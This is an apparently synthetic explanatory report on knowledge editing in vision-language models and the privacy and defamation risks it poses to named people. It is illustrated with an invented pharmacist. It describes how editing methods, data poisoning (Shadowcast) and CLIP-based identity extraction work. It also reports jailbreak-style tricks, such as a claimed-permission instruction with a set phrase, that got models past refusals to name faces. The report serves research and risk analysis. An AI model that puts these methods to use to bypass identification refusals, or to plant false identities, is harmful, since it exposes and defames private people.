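# Editing What Vision-Language Models Know About Named People: Privacy and Misinformation Risks

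## How a vision-language model names a person, and what an edit changes

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph of a well-known person, many VLMs can name the person and then use the name to give details such as an employer, birthplace or career. They learned this information in training, and some of it is wrong, out of date, or about people who would rather not be included. Knowledge editing is a family of techniques for changing one such item after training, without retraining the model from scratch. A developer can use it to give a face a new name, replace a wrong name or remove a person, and so can anyone else with a copy of the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts and that store this information.

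Nora Velling, an invented example, is a pharmacist in a small port town who once ran for the local council and lost. A few photographs from that campaign are still online. A VLM may never have learned to identify her, may identify her correctly, or may mistake her for someone else, and an edit has different consequences for her in each case.

### From a photograph to a name

Suppose a customer photographs Nora at her counter, uploads the picture and asks "Who is this?" Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, describe a typical VLM as three parts in sequence. A vision encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers describing what is in it. A projector, often a very small network, converts those into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted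 picture and the question together and produces an answer piece by piece. None of these parts contains a list of faces with names beside them, so if the model answers "Nora Velling", it produces the name through the same word prediction it uses for every other answer.

VLMs are mediocre at matching faces. In *Parametric Multimodal User Memory*, Li and Shi (2026) tested matching the faces of 20 people across different ages. Matching with a VLM's vision vectors identified the right person 54% of the time, compared with 81% for ArcFace, a network used only for faces. A VLM differs from a face matcher in how much information it associates with a name once it has one.

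Getting from the face to those facts takes two steps. The model has to form an internal pattern that stands for the particular person or thing before it can recall what it holds about them. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) explains why the second step often fails. When a question contains the written name, the early layers of the language model fetch the facts while processing it. If the question comes with a picture instead, the pattern may not form until the middle layers, after the computation has passed the layers that fetch the facts.

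Venhoff and colleagues asked 14 VLMs the same questions with pictures and in text, excluding every picture that the VLM had misidentified. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures. Accuracy fell from 30% to 19% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model used in most editing experiments, but only from 77% to 73% for GPT-4o. Copying early-layer outputs from the text-only model into three LLaVA models recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when the copies went to random positions. This is decent evidence that timing is a large part of the cause. Letting the model write out its reasoning first also helped most models, and raised GPT-4o to 79% on pictures, level with its score on text.

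The gap therefore gives Nora little protection, because anyone who gets her name out of the model can type it into a second question. Newer results also suggest that models fail more often because they lack the fact than because the question uses a photo instead of a name. *GraphSeer* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.5-27B named the pictured subject for 35% and 47% of queries on two test sets, but gave a related fact from the photo, such as a footballer's club, for only 6% and 11%. Putting the name in the question raised those figures to 8% and 14%. The test sets covered subjects of all kinds, many of them obscure, and for most the model could not produce the fact either way.

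### Two kinds of knowledge, and a habit of silence

A vision-language model uses different knowledge to name a person than to recall facts about them. An image-entity binding, written (i, e), links an image i to an entity e, such as a face to "Nora Velling". A relational fact is information the model stores about a named person, written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Nora Velling, works as, pharmacist).

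*MC-MKE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds a benchmark on this split because bindings and facts can go wrong separately. A model that mistakes a picture of the footballer Alexis Mac Allister for Lionel Messi has a bad binding, while one that recognizes Messi but gives the wrong club has a bad fact. Both errors can produce the same wrong answer, and repairing either one can produce the same right answer. For example, a model might mistake a photo of Messi for Mac Allister and answer that the man plays for Liverpool. An editing method can correct that answer by teaching the model that Mac Allister plays for Inter Miami, but the model then still gives the face the wrong name and also has the wrong club for Mac Allister.

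Facts about one person may be closely linked inside the model. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports single neurons in language models that act as access points to one entity. Suppressing such a neuron kept the model from recalling facts about that entity, and the same neuron responded to aliases, typos and other languages. The pattern was strongest in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and weaker in other families, so it is too early to assume that every model has a single neuron for a given person.

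A model may refuse to name a person it can identify. Refusal, whether trained or imposed, leaves the underlying knowledge in place. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) gives a typical case in which a VLM was asked for the identity and personal details of someone in costume, declined, and offered to talk about the costume. This response doesn't show whether the model could identify the person.

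A model may also fail to name a person because it does not recognize them. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), Barack Obama and Donald Trump were the only celebrities InternVL3.5-14B recognized in every test photo. It recognized Cristiano Ronaldo in one of four, and once called him Paul Walker. A wrong name is better evidence of ignorance than "I don't know", which could also be a refusal. In *MMPB* (2025), GPT-4o answered "Unknown" about a person even after being given a labelled reference photo, and its output attributed this to safety rules, not lack of ability. But a model's account of its own workings is weak evidence about them, so asking the model does not settle whether it refused or did not know.

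### What counts as an edit

A knowledge edit is a targeted change meant to alter one thing a model knows and leave the rest alone. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, an edit has four ingredients: an image i, a question x, the old answer y and the wanted answer y′. Write f(i, x; θ) for the answer of a model with parameters θ. Before the edit,

f(i, x; θ) = y,

and the edit has to find new parameters θ′ such that

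f(i, x; θ′) = y′,

while answers to unrelated questions stay as they were. For Nora, i might be the counter photo, x "Who is this?", y the name of some other woman, and y′ "Nora Velling". Some methods never touch θ and get to y′ by adding something around the model. Researchers count those as edits too.

Three measures recur in nearly all the experiments, sometimes under other names:

- Efficacy (or reliability) is success on the very question used for the edit. The counter photo with "Who is this?" now gives "Nora Velling".
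- Generality is whether the edit carries over to other wordings and other photos. "Can you name this woman?" works, and so does a picture of Nora on the beach.
- Locality (or specificity) is whether everything else stays put. A different pharmacist with similar hair gets the same answer as before the edit, and so does a question about the capital of Peru.

High efficacy is easy to reach and is little evidence of a good edit by itself. Wu and colleagues found that edits which pass this test often cause identity confusion, in which the model mixes up two people even in text-only questions. Generality scores can also overstate an edit's success. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, corrected 500 of a model's answers about whether a pictured bird was a water or a land species, then tested it on new photos of the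 same species. Fine-tuning, the simplest editing method, scored 85% overall but only 61% for water birds in front of water, because the edit partly depended on the background. The study did not cover edits to faces, but the same problem could arise there. An edit made from one photo of Nora may partly depend on the shelves behind her.

A fourth measure, portability, is whether the model also applies facts linked to the new name. For example, if the model now calls the woman in the photo Nora Velling, it should also answer "pharmacist" when asked what she does. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts such dependent questions as part of generality, so a generality score can cover more in one paper than in another.

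### Insertion, correction and removal

Insertion adds a person the model did not know. The old answer y is "I don't know" or a wrong guess, and the new answer y′ is Nora's name. Nora might want this herself, so that the app her blind father uses to describe photographs can tell him when she is in one. But a customer with a grudge could make the same edit to a model that thousands of strangers use, and add the pharmacy's address as a relational fact. Anyone with a snapshot of her could then find out who she is and where she works.

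Correction replaces a wrong name or fact. Suppose the model labels Nora's campaign photos "Petra Lomond", the name of another invented woman, who has a conviction for insurance fraud. Changing y = "Petra Lomond" to y′ = "Nora Velling" would clear Nora. But the definition does not require y′ to be true, so someone could use the same operation and software to swap the names and make the model identify Nora, a pharmacist, as a convicted fraudster. Even an honest correction can harm Nora's privacy, because the model no longer misnames her and can now reveal who she is.

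Removal deletes a person from the model's answers, so y is "Nora Velling" and y′ is any answer that does not identify her. She would ask for removal if a stalker were using old campaign pictures to find her. If she runs for the council again, a rival might also want her removed, so that a voter who photographs her poster learns nothing from the model. Removal is the hardest of the three edits to define formally, because a model that has lost the binding between her face and her name gives the same answer to x as one that has only learned to decline, and testing that one answer cannot distinguish them. Removing the binding also leaves the text facts about her in place. Unlearning, which is training meant to remove the influence of chosen data, targets the knowledge itself, here everything about one person.

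### How the methods work

Fine-tuning means training the model a little more on the photo and the question, adjusting some weights until it gives the wanted answer. These weights can be in the language model or on the vision side. With a single example the model tends to overfit, and both generality and locality suffer, as Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*.

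MEND uses a set of small trained networks to edit a model. Fine-tuning computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to make the wanted answer more likely. MEND's networks turn this gradient into a more targeted update. They are trained on many practice edits, with separate penalties for failing on a rephrased question and for disturbing an unrelated answer. The networks can be small because, for a single example, the gradient of a d × d weight matrix is the product δuᵀ of two vectors. They therefore handle 2d numbers instead of d², where d is around 10,000 in some models. The edited matrix is W − α δ̃ũᵀ, where W is the original matrix, the tildes mark the networks' output, and α is a learned step size.

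Locate-and-edit methods look for the place where a fact sits. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave a text-only model sentences about a subject such as the Space Needle, scrambled the subject's name with noise so that the model lost the answer, and then restored internal states one at a time to see which of them brought "Seattle" back. The decisive ones included middle layers at the last piece of the subject's name. Their method, ROME, treats a weight matrix there as a lookup table. It computes a key k\* for the subject and a value v\* that yields the new fact, and sets

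Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ,

with Λ chosen so that Ŵk\* = v\*. The matrix C, which summarizes keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, keeps the disturbance to other entries small. MEMIT extends the idea to many facts at once. Because the key comes from a written name, ROME is a more natural fit for changing where Nora works than for changing who the model sees in a photo.

These edits are fast. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), the MEMIT paper, reports that 10,000 edits to the text model GPT-J took 98 seconds with MEND and about 12 hours with ROME (roughly four seconds per edit).

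The remaining methods leave the model's weights unchanged. SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, keeps edits in an external memory. A small classifier checks whether a question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a second model answers using that edit; otherwise, the original model answers. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt ahead of the user's question, along with worked examples of when to use the fact and when to ignore it. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) writes this as an editing prompt joined to the query. Li and Shi's system inserts a person by storing a numerical key for their face in a table attached to a frozen model. This requires no training, and adding a thousand identities takes about half a millisecond.

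*VLKEB* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these methods on LLaVA-1.5, one edit at a time. The image locality column reports the hardest test, because it uses pictures that resemble the edited one.

| Method | What changes | Can the operator switch it off? | Efficacy | Image locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (language layers) | Weights | Only by restoring the old weights | 99.6% | 29.2% | 30.2% |
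| MEND | Weights | Only by restoring the old weights | 99.5% | 90.1% | 40.4% |
| ROME, MEMIT | Weights | Only by restoring the old weights | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| SERAC | External memory | Yes, delete the entry | 99.9% | 1.9% | 45.0% |
| IKE | Prompt | Yes, drop the prompt | 100.0% | 14.3% | 63.3% |

SERAC's result is 1.9% because its classifier uses only the text of a question. "Who is this?" is the same text whoever is in the picture, so questions about look-alikes go to the wrong model. This is a bad failure when the subjects are people, because the error affects someone who happens to look like Nora.

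Whether an edit can be undone matters as much as how well it scores. SERAC returns exactly the original model's answers when its memory is empty, so whoever runs the service can undo an edit immediately. But this also means that an external edit that hides Nora leaves the model's knowledge of her intact. Weight edits, by contrast, are part of the model file, so someone who downloads an edited open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, change and republish) cannot undo the edit without the original. Prompt edits are reversible, but *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) warns that users may not notice them, though it reports detecting them with high accuracy in experiments using only the ten most likely next words and their probabilities.

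### The benchmarks, and the people in them

Research on editing VLMs began in 2023 with MMEdit, a benchmark that Cheng, Tian and colleagues presented in *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2023). It used captions and general questions about pictures and did not focus on names; its opening example corrects "ladder" to "barrier". In 2024 Li, Du and colleagues, in *MIKE*, moved to specific entities and kept only 1,103, all of which the tested models had failed to recognize, so the benchmark tests insertion. VLKEB, the same year, tested edits to entities the models already knew. It has 8,174 cases, includes the portability measure, and uses real photographs in place of the generated images in MMEdit's generality test. MC-MKE then separated bindings from facts. In 2025 Du, Jiang and colleagues, in *MMKE-Bench*, replaced triples with free-form descriptions and added "user-specific"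 edits, which teach a model about one user's pets, belongings or favorite singers.

Research on editing these models often uses real people. They are the largest group in MIKE, at 28% of its entities, and its worked example is Donald Trump. VLKEB's example edit makes a model identify a picture of Messi as Cristiano Ronaldo. MMKE-Bench gives Zlatan Ibrahimović Wayne Rooney's face, a false nationality and a false club, and its user-specific edits attach made-up personal histories to actual singers and actors. An edit by Wu and colleagues changes Joe Biden to Trump. Researchers choose false answers deliberately, because a false answer cannot have been in the model beforehand and so proves that the edit worked. As a result, putting the wrong name on a real person's face is a standard laboratory exercise, and the code for it is public.

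The five benchmarks include almost no private individuals. Their named people come from collections tied to Wikipedia and similar sources, or from lists of celebrities, and such people usually appear many times in a model's training data. We can mostly only guess how well any of these methods would work on someone with six photos online. None of the benchmarks includes removal, so evidence on removal has to come from the separate literature on unlearning.

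### Three views of the risk

People who take these capabilities seriously disagree about what editing means for someone like Nora Velling. One view is that editing adds a new danger, because it lets a stranger attach her name, or a criminal's, to her face in a model that otherwise behaves normally, and then distribute that model. A second view is that recognition itself is the danger, and that editing has a small marginal risk, meaning it makes little harm possible beyond what people can already do without it. A third view is that editing is a remedy she is owed, because a model that misnames or exposes her will keep doing so until somebody changes it.

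## The view that editing gives attackers a new way to expose or defame people

The argument that editing is itself dangerous comes mostly from research on text models. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make it most fully in *Position*. They argue that editing methods suit attackers, that researchers have already used them for harmful ends in experiments, that model-sharing sites republish altered models without checking them, and that few users or regulators are watching for the problem. None of their evidence involves photographs, so applying the argument to Nora Velling means extending it from text to faces.

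### Why editing suits an attacker

An attacker needs little money, data or skill. Free software libraries apply many editing methods to many models and come with example code. Most methods need one example of the new fact, whereas ordinary fine-tuning needs hundreds or thousands. On LLaMA-7B, a text model from 2023, MEND made ten edits in under 7 seconds and MEMIT took almost 170. The MEND figure excludes the time to train its editing networks, which an attacker would have to do even for a single edit.

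The edits can also be accurate. On GPT2-XL, a text model from 2019, ROME succeeded on 99.8% of the edited questions and 88.1% of reworded ones. ROME changes a single matrix and leaves the model's size and speed unchanged, so a user sees no outward sign of the edit.

LLaMA-7B and GPT2-XL are old and small, so their figures don't show how easily someone could edit a current model. But altering a model has become easier since then. Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *TrojanMaxxing* that AI agents could maliciously alter open VLMs on request for under $30 a model, though the tests covered content moderation and text reading, not faces.

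### What malicious edits have done in experiments

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, inserted false claims into five text models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some were everyday claims, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", and others used specialist terms from science and medicine. After ROME edits, Llama3-8B gave the false answer to 90% of direct questions about the everyday claims and 52% about the specialist ones. When questions approached the claim indirectly, for example by asking about "immunizations" instead of vaccines, the rates fell to 72% and 29%. The gap on specialist claims was wider for one version of Mistral-7B, which gave the false answer to 83% of direct questions and 17% of indirect ones.

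A false claim about Nora is probably closer to the specialist kind, because a model's training data contains very little about her. If so, an edit would often work on the question the attacker targeted but fail on many related ones. The test included no claims about private individuals, so this is a guess based on the most similar claims it did include.

In the same study, inserting one biased sentence about gender into Llama3-8B with ROME led to more biased answers about gender, and also about race, religion and sexual orientation. Youssef and colleagues review similar work on safety training, in which editing an unethical answer into a model made it give more unethical answers on other topics. This could matter for privacy, since a trained refusal is sometimes all that stops a VLM from naming a stranger. But those experiments did not test whether an edit weakens that refusal.

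In one experiment, edited models spread false facts to unedited ones during conversation, and the spread was more successful the longer the conversation lasted. The researchers had first trained the edited models to be more persuasive, so editing alone does not explain the spread.

### How far a false fact travels

A model may repeat a false fact when asked but not use it in reasoning. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this difference. The attacker chooses what to insert and how, and can either change the model or add text to its prompt, but cannot retrain the model or see its training data. The attacker wants the false fact to affect later reasoning while the model otherwise behaves normally.

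The benchmark combines existing datasets into 1,995 single-step questions and 4,868 multi-step ones. The single-step questions cover false everyday claims (968), false specialist claims (100), bias (127) and unsafe behavior (800). Answering the multi-step questions requires combining an edited fact with other facts. For example, if an edit gives a man the wrong nationality, answering "Who leads his country?" requires the false nationality and a true fact about that country's government.

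Mao and colleagues edited five open text models (GPT2-XL, Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B). They also tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, but only by adding text to the prompt. The results for Llama3-8B depended heavily on the editing method. WISE, like SERAC, stores edits in a separate memory.

| Method | Gives the false answer when asked directly | Leaves answers outside the edit's scope unchanged | Reaches the multi-step answer the edit implies (before → after) |
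|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.1% | 41.7% | 15.6% → 21.0% |
| MEMIT | 72.1% | 36.8% | 15.0% → 16.1% |
| IKE | 60.3% | 64.1% | 13.8% → 30.1% |
| WISE | 100% | 100% | 13.3% → 47.9% |

ROME inserted nearly every false fact, but the model seldom reasoned from them. Stronger models did so more often. With the best prompt-based method, DeepSeek-R1 reached the implied answer 70% of the time and GPT-4 69%, though a question counted as correct if the model answered any one of its several wordings correctly. DeepSeek-R1 fell to 46% when the researchers supplied all 3,000 sets of edits at once. The prompt-based results are weak evidence about altered weights, because they assume an attacker who already controls the prompt.

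Edits that reflected real changes in the world carried over to multi-step questions better than edits that inserted false facts. ROME's multi-step score on Llama3-8B was 46% for real changes, compared with 21% for false facts. Mao and colleagues conclude that a model absorbs plausible claims more easily, which would increase the risk to people targeted with believable lies. But about three quarters of the questions about real changes needed only two steps, compared with 38% of the questions about false facts, so having fewer steps may explain part of the difference.

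Five misinformation edits with ROME barely changed Llama3-8B's general ability. Its scores on two tests of general knowledge fell from 62.2% to 61.1% and from 33.0% to 31.9%. Its score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 85.2% to 83.9%, and its mathematics score stayed at 99.6%. Chen and colleagues had reported similar results, but the two studies are not fully independent, since their published figures for Llama3-8B after bias edits are identical to the second decimal.

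Scores on general tests stayed flat after the edits, but ROME changed more than half of the answers that it should have left alone. General tests can miss this kind of damage, which helps an attacker go unnoticed. An edit aimed at Nora might also change what the model says about other people.

### How an altered model reaches other people

An edit on someone's own computer misleads nobody else until that person shares the model or builds a service on it. Youssef and colleagues imagine an attacker who publishes a model for summarizing news. The model may summarize well and come with a believable account of its training, but it also contains a few political falsehoods. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, do not check whether such accounts are complete, and publishers often describe very little. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging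 Face in which publishers had disclosed the training data for only 14%.

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin tried a version of this with a real model. They edited the text model GPT-J-6B to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from EleutherAI, the group that made the original. According to the AI Incident Database, the page had a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but no notice that the model would spread disinformation. Hugging Face disabled the page after the two publicly admitted what they had done.

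Huynh and Hardouin's evidence that the edit was hard to spot is thin. The edited and original models differed by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, but that is a test of toxic language, which a false fact about the moon should not affect. Their company was also about to launch a tool for proving where models come from. Still, the upload shows that an edited model could sit on a public site under a lookalike name.

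Models published under lookalike names can attract a large audience. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reported that in May 2026 a fake copy of an OpenAI release appeared among Hugging Face's trending projects, with over 200,000 downloads. The harm came from malicious software packaged with the model, not from edited knowledge, but the people who downloaded it mistook a fake copy for the real release, and the republished-model scenario depends on the same mistake.

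Taking down the original may also come too late, because copies stay available after the first upload is removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately stripped out safety training, and 8,164 compressed copies, mostly uploaded by other accounts. People seek out these models because of the alteration, whereas they would need some other reason to copy a model with a hidden edit. If they did copy it, Nora would have the same difficulty getting every copy removed.

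Developers often fine-tune models they download, which can accidentally remove edits. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, measured how many survive. In GPT-J with 1,000 MEMIT edits, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute reduced the edits' success rate from 99% to 85%. In Llama2 with 1,000 edits by AlphaEdit, a related method, it fell from 93% to 50%. So when a developer fine-tunes an altered model, neither the attacker nor the developer can be sure whether a particular falsehood remains.

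### Who would notice

Youssef and colleagues expect most users to miss a malicious edit even when they see its effects. People tend to trust fluent, well-organized text, and if an answer looks wrong, they will probably assume the AI made an ordinary mistake. Regulators had paid little attention to malicious editing when Youssef and colleagues surveyed the rules in early 2025. The EU's AI Act mentioned deliberate tampering with models, but most other rules dealt with training and training data.

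The paper rates how vulnerable four groups are, based on the researchers' judgment rather than measurements. Companies that create models and developers who fine-tune them rank low because they have the skills to protect themselves. People who run open models directly rank in the middle. People who only read a model's output, such as in a news article or social media post, rank high because they often don't know that a model was involved.

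All four groups make models, use them or read their output. An edit can harm Nora even if she does none of these things. A customer could learn her name from an altered model, or mistake her for a criminal because of it, without her knowing the model exists.

### From false facts to faces

Applying this argument to photographs is an inference, and some parts of it are better supported than others. The first harm is exposure, in which an attacker edits a model so that it can name a private person from a photo. The MIKE benchmark tests a form of insertion close to this. Its tasks include naming the subject of a new photo, writing a caption that includes the name, and determining whether the subject appears in a crowded picture. A model that could do the last task for Nora could help someone look for her in photographs of a town festival.

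Li and colleagues reported that existing methods struggled with these tasks, especially captions, though they did better with two to four pictures of the subject. They tested BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, two VLMs from 2023, on subjects that had Wikipedia entries, and most of these subjects were not people. So an attacker could plausibly insert Nora into a model, but these results do not show how reliably the model would then recognize her.

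The second harm is misnaming. The clearest demonstration with faces used data poisoning (planting misleading examples in a model's training data) rather than a knowledge edit. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) made LLaVA-1.5 identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden in over 95% of new photos by adding 50 such examples to a training set of 3,500. The error persisted when the question was reworded, and scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed. A VLM can therefore link one person's face to the wrong name while otherwise appearing normal. Both men are among the most photographed people in the world, so the result does not show whether an edit could do the same to someone with six photos online.

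The third harm is defamation. Suppose an edit makes a model call Nora "Petra Lomond", the woman with the fraud conviction. To mention the conviction too, the model must know about it and connect it with the newly named face. EditRisk-Bench found that edited text models are bad at completing this kind of chain, and edited VLMs likewise scored far lower on portability than on efficacy in VLKEB. The wrong name could harm Nora even if the model never mentions the conviction, because a user can look up Petra Lomond elsewhere. An attacker might instead leave Nora's name alone and attach a false fact to it. That would be a text edit, for which the results on specialist claims are the best guide.

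A false claim about a private person is harder to notice than the false facts in these experiments, which makes the argument stronger. Many people would know that Gagarin did not walk on the moon, but a stranger who photographs a pharmacist can't tell that the model has given the wrong name, and no standard benchmark includes questions about her. The argument is weaker in that fewer people would be misled. A lie about vaccines can mislead anyone who asks the altered model about them, while a lie about the pharmacist's face misleads only people who show that model a picture of her. Publishing a model to thousands of strangers is an inefficient way to reach the few hundred people whose opinion of her matters. The danger is greater if the altered model runs inside something those people already use, such as a local shop's security system or an employer's screening tool.

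### Three objections and the replies

Youssef and colleagues discuss three objections to their position. The first is that editing ruins models. A single ROME edit has sometimes made a model collapse, and long series of edits with ROME or MEMIT have made models forget earlier edits and eventually become useless. Youssef and colleagues reply that later versions of ROME avoid most of these failures and that other families of methods don't seem to have them. The objection is weak when the target is one person, because an attacker would need only a few edits and could discard any model that broke.

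Another objection is that most people use commercial services such as ChatGPT, whose owners control the model. The reply is that journalists and organizations with confidential material often prefer to run open models themselves, and that their output reaches many other readers. An employee with access to a commercial model's weights could also alter it. These points show that some people are exposed to edited models, but not how many. Neither the paper nor the later evidence on republished models documents a hidden edit harming a real person.

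The last objection is that editing creates no new kind of risk, because unedited models already produce falsehoods and biased answers. Youssef and colleagues reply that edits can be more targeted and more severe, and that they can evade checks that look for patterns across many answers. An edit about one pharmacist would leave no such pattern. They make a convincing case that the edit would be hard to find, but they don't establish how much worse off Nora would be than she already is with an unedited model that can recognize faces.

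## The view that recognition is the risk and editing adds little

Some people argue that recognition is a greater risk than editing because VLMs already connect thousands of faces with names, and the main things keeping those names from users are refusals and company rules. If so, someone who wants to expose a person seldom needs to edit a model, and limiting recognition would protect more people than preventing malicious edits. The evidence is strong for people with many photographs online but much weaker for someone like Nora Velling, although there are other ways to identify her without editing a model.

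### Names that models learn in training

Much of the evidence concerns CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. OpenAI trained the original on about 400 million images and captions from the web, and other groups have since trained open versions on far more. Many VLMs use CLIP's image half as their vision encoder. CLIP turns an image x into a vector v and a text z into a vector w, and the score is

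sim(x, z) = e^τ · (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖),

where τ is a number that stays the same for every pair. The score is highest when the two vectors point the same way. Web captions often contain names, so CLIP learns to give a high score to a face and a name that it has seen together.

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, used this to test whether a particular person was in the training data. The tester needs the person's name and several photos of them. For each photo, CLIP picks the best-fitting name from a long list that includes the real one, and the tester repeats this with differently worded captions. If CLIP picks the right name for most photos under enough of the wordings, the tester concludes that the model was trained on that person. The test worked on people who had each appeared only 75 times among 2.8 million image-caption pairs. People could also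 use the test to find out whether a company had trained on their pictures and, if so, ask for deletion under data-protection law.

The test performed worse on a larger and more varied group. In 2025, Webster and Furon repeated it on about 8,000 people in *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, compared with roughly 500 in the original study. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the people who were not in the training data, the test correctly flagged 45% to 55% of those who were, depending on the CLIP model.

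That test requires the name in advance. Webster and Furon's main experiment put names to faces the attacker could not name. The attacker has photos of a stranger and a list of about a million names, mostly from Wikipedia's pages on living people, with the right one somewhere among them. CLIP scores every photo against "A photo of" each name, and the attacker counts how often each name comes out on top. If f₁ is the count for the leading name and f₂ the count for the runner-up, the attacker accepts the leading name only when

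f₁ / f₂ > τ,

where τ is now a threshold that the attacker chooses. Wrong answers tend to have several close rivals, often people who share a first or last name, so a high threshold removes most of them.

With several hundred photos of each person, an attacker could recover the names of about a third of the people from the most vulnerable CLIP model, with fewer than 0.5% of the accepted names wrong. With ten photos of each person, the attacker could recover 19% of the names. Other models were much harder to exploit at that error limit. From one of them, the attacker could recover fewer than 1% of the names, but this rose to 39% when the attacker tolerated errors in 5% of accepted names.

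An attacker can also find a person's name without a list of candidate names. For each person, Webster and Furon trained a small language model to write captions that CLIP would score highly for 50 photos of that person. During training, the captions moved towards the right profession and then towards particular names. The correct name appeared for 9% to 13% of the 4,000 people they tried.

Blurring faces in the training images did not prevent this. The developers of one family of CLIP models had done so to protect privacy, yet an attacker could still extract 16% of the names from one of these models at the strict standard. Another depended heavily on what surrounded the face. When Webster and Furon cropped the attacker's photos tightly, the share of names they could extract from it with 95% accuracy fell from 36% to 2%. When they kept the surroundings but heavily blurred the face, the share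 fell to 0.25%. The model apparently needed both the face and its surroundings, and the blurring of the training images had left enough of each.

These results establish that image models memorize many well-known people, but they are much weaker evidence about private people like Nora, who has only a few photographs from one losing campaign. Most of the people in the test had their names in more than ten captions of a public training set, and the test collection held hundreds of photos of each.

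### What refusals hold back

CLIP only produces scores, while a chatbot can answer "Who is this?" directly, so companies have trained many chatbots not to. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that the company got GPT-4V, its vision model, to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people, and reduced its accuracy at naming them to 0%. OpenAI's internal tests covered celebrities, members of Congress, and its own employees, who stood in for private people. The refusal rate doesn't measure how many of these people the model could have named.

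The rule put blind users at a disadvantage. People testing Be My AI, an app that used GPT-4V to describe photographs aloud, asked about the faces of people they met and of their relatives. OpenAI chose to let the app describe faces without naming anyone, and said it hoped to find a way to let blind people identify others as sighted people do. Under that rule, Nora's father would not hear her name even if the model had learned it.

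Refusals were fairly easy to get around. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Pixtral-12B all rejected plain requests for a name, so Webster and Furon disguised the request, for example by asking for a description of the subject of an artwork. They gave each model one photo of each of 4,000 people and asked for about ten names. GPT-4o's list included the right name for 52.5% of the people, Gemini's for 33.5% and Pixtral's for 8.4%. When the researchers used CLIP to choose one name from each list, and accepted as many of its choices as they could while keeping 95% of them correct, GPT-4o's figure fell to 22%. At that level of reliability, a stranger with one photo of a public figure still had about a one in five chance of getting the person's name from GPT-4o.

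Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may know more people or refuse more firmly. But simple tricks still worked in July 2025. Given a photo of Barack Obama on the 2008 campaign trail and an instruction to list notable people, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5-VL named him. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused until the instruction added that they had permission and had to begin with a set phrase. Both then named him, so refusing had not removed the knowledge.

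The companies' rules differed as much as their models. OpenAI's usage policy told users not to compromise the privacy of others, and Anthropic's had a similar rule. Anthropic's guidance, as Webster and Furon quote it, also said that Claude never names a person in an image or implies that it recognizes them. Google limited its reverse image search results when the picture showed a face, but its Gemini model named public figures on request. A private person therefore can't count on one industry-wide rule. People who run an open-weight model themselves face no such limits in practice, since they can choose a model that rarely refuses or one of the thousands of copies whose makers have removed the safety training.

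### Why tests of recognition disagree

One model can recognize a celebrity that another cannot. *VLMs Need Words*, which reported InternVL3.5-14B's failures with famous faces, also tested three Qwen3-VL models and two Gemma 3 models on 14 East Asian men, including Bruce Lee, Jackie Chan and the seven members of the band BTS. A man counted as recognized if the model named him correctly in at least one of four pictures. Each of the five models recognized between 8 and 11 of the men, while InternVL3.5-14B recognized none. The comparison is slightly unfair to InternVL, because its prompt required a name in a fixed format. The researchers also picked this group because the models did better on it than on others, such as African men, so the Qwen and Gemma scores probably overstate how well those models recognize famous people in general.

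That study counted "unable to identify" as a failure, whether the model did not recognize the person or refused to name them. Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a less direct test in *Mandela-Bench*. They altered famous images so that only knowledge of the subject could reveal the change, such as by adding George Orwell, who died in 1950, to a photograph of the 1986 World Cup final. They asked 36 models whether each picture was real, and why. They counted a reply with no verdict as a miss, so their scores also did not separate refusals from lack of knowledge.

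Gemini-3.8-Flash pointed out the wrong or missing person in 27.5% of the pictures where someone's presence was the error. Every other model did so in less than 10%. When asked in text whether the person could have attended the event, the three strongest models were right at least 80% of the time, so the obstacle was not a lack of facts. Bao and colleagues conclude that the models often failed to recognize the face.

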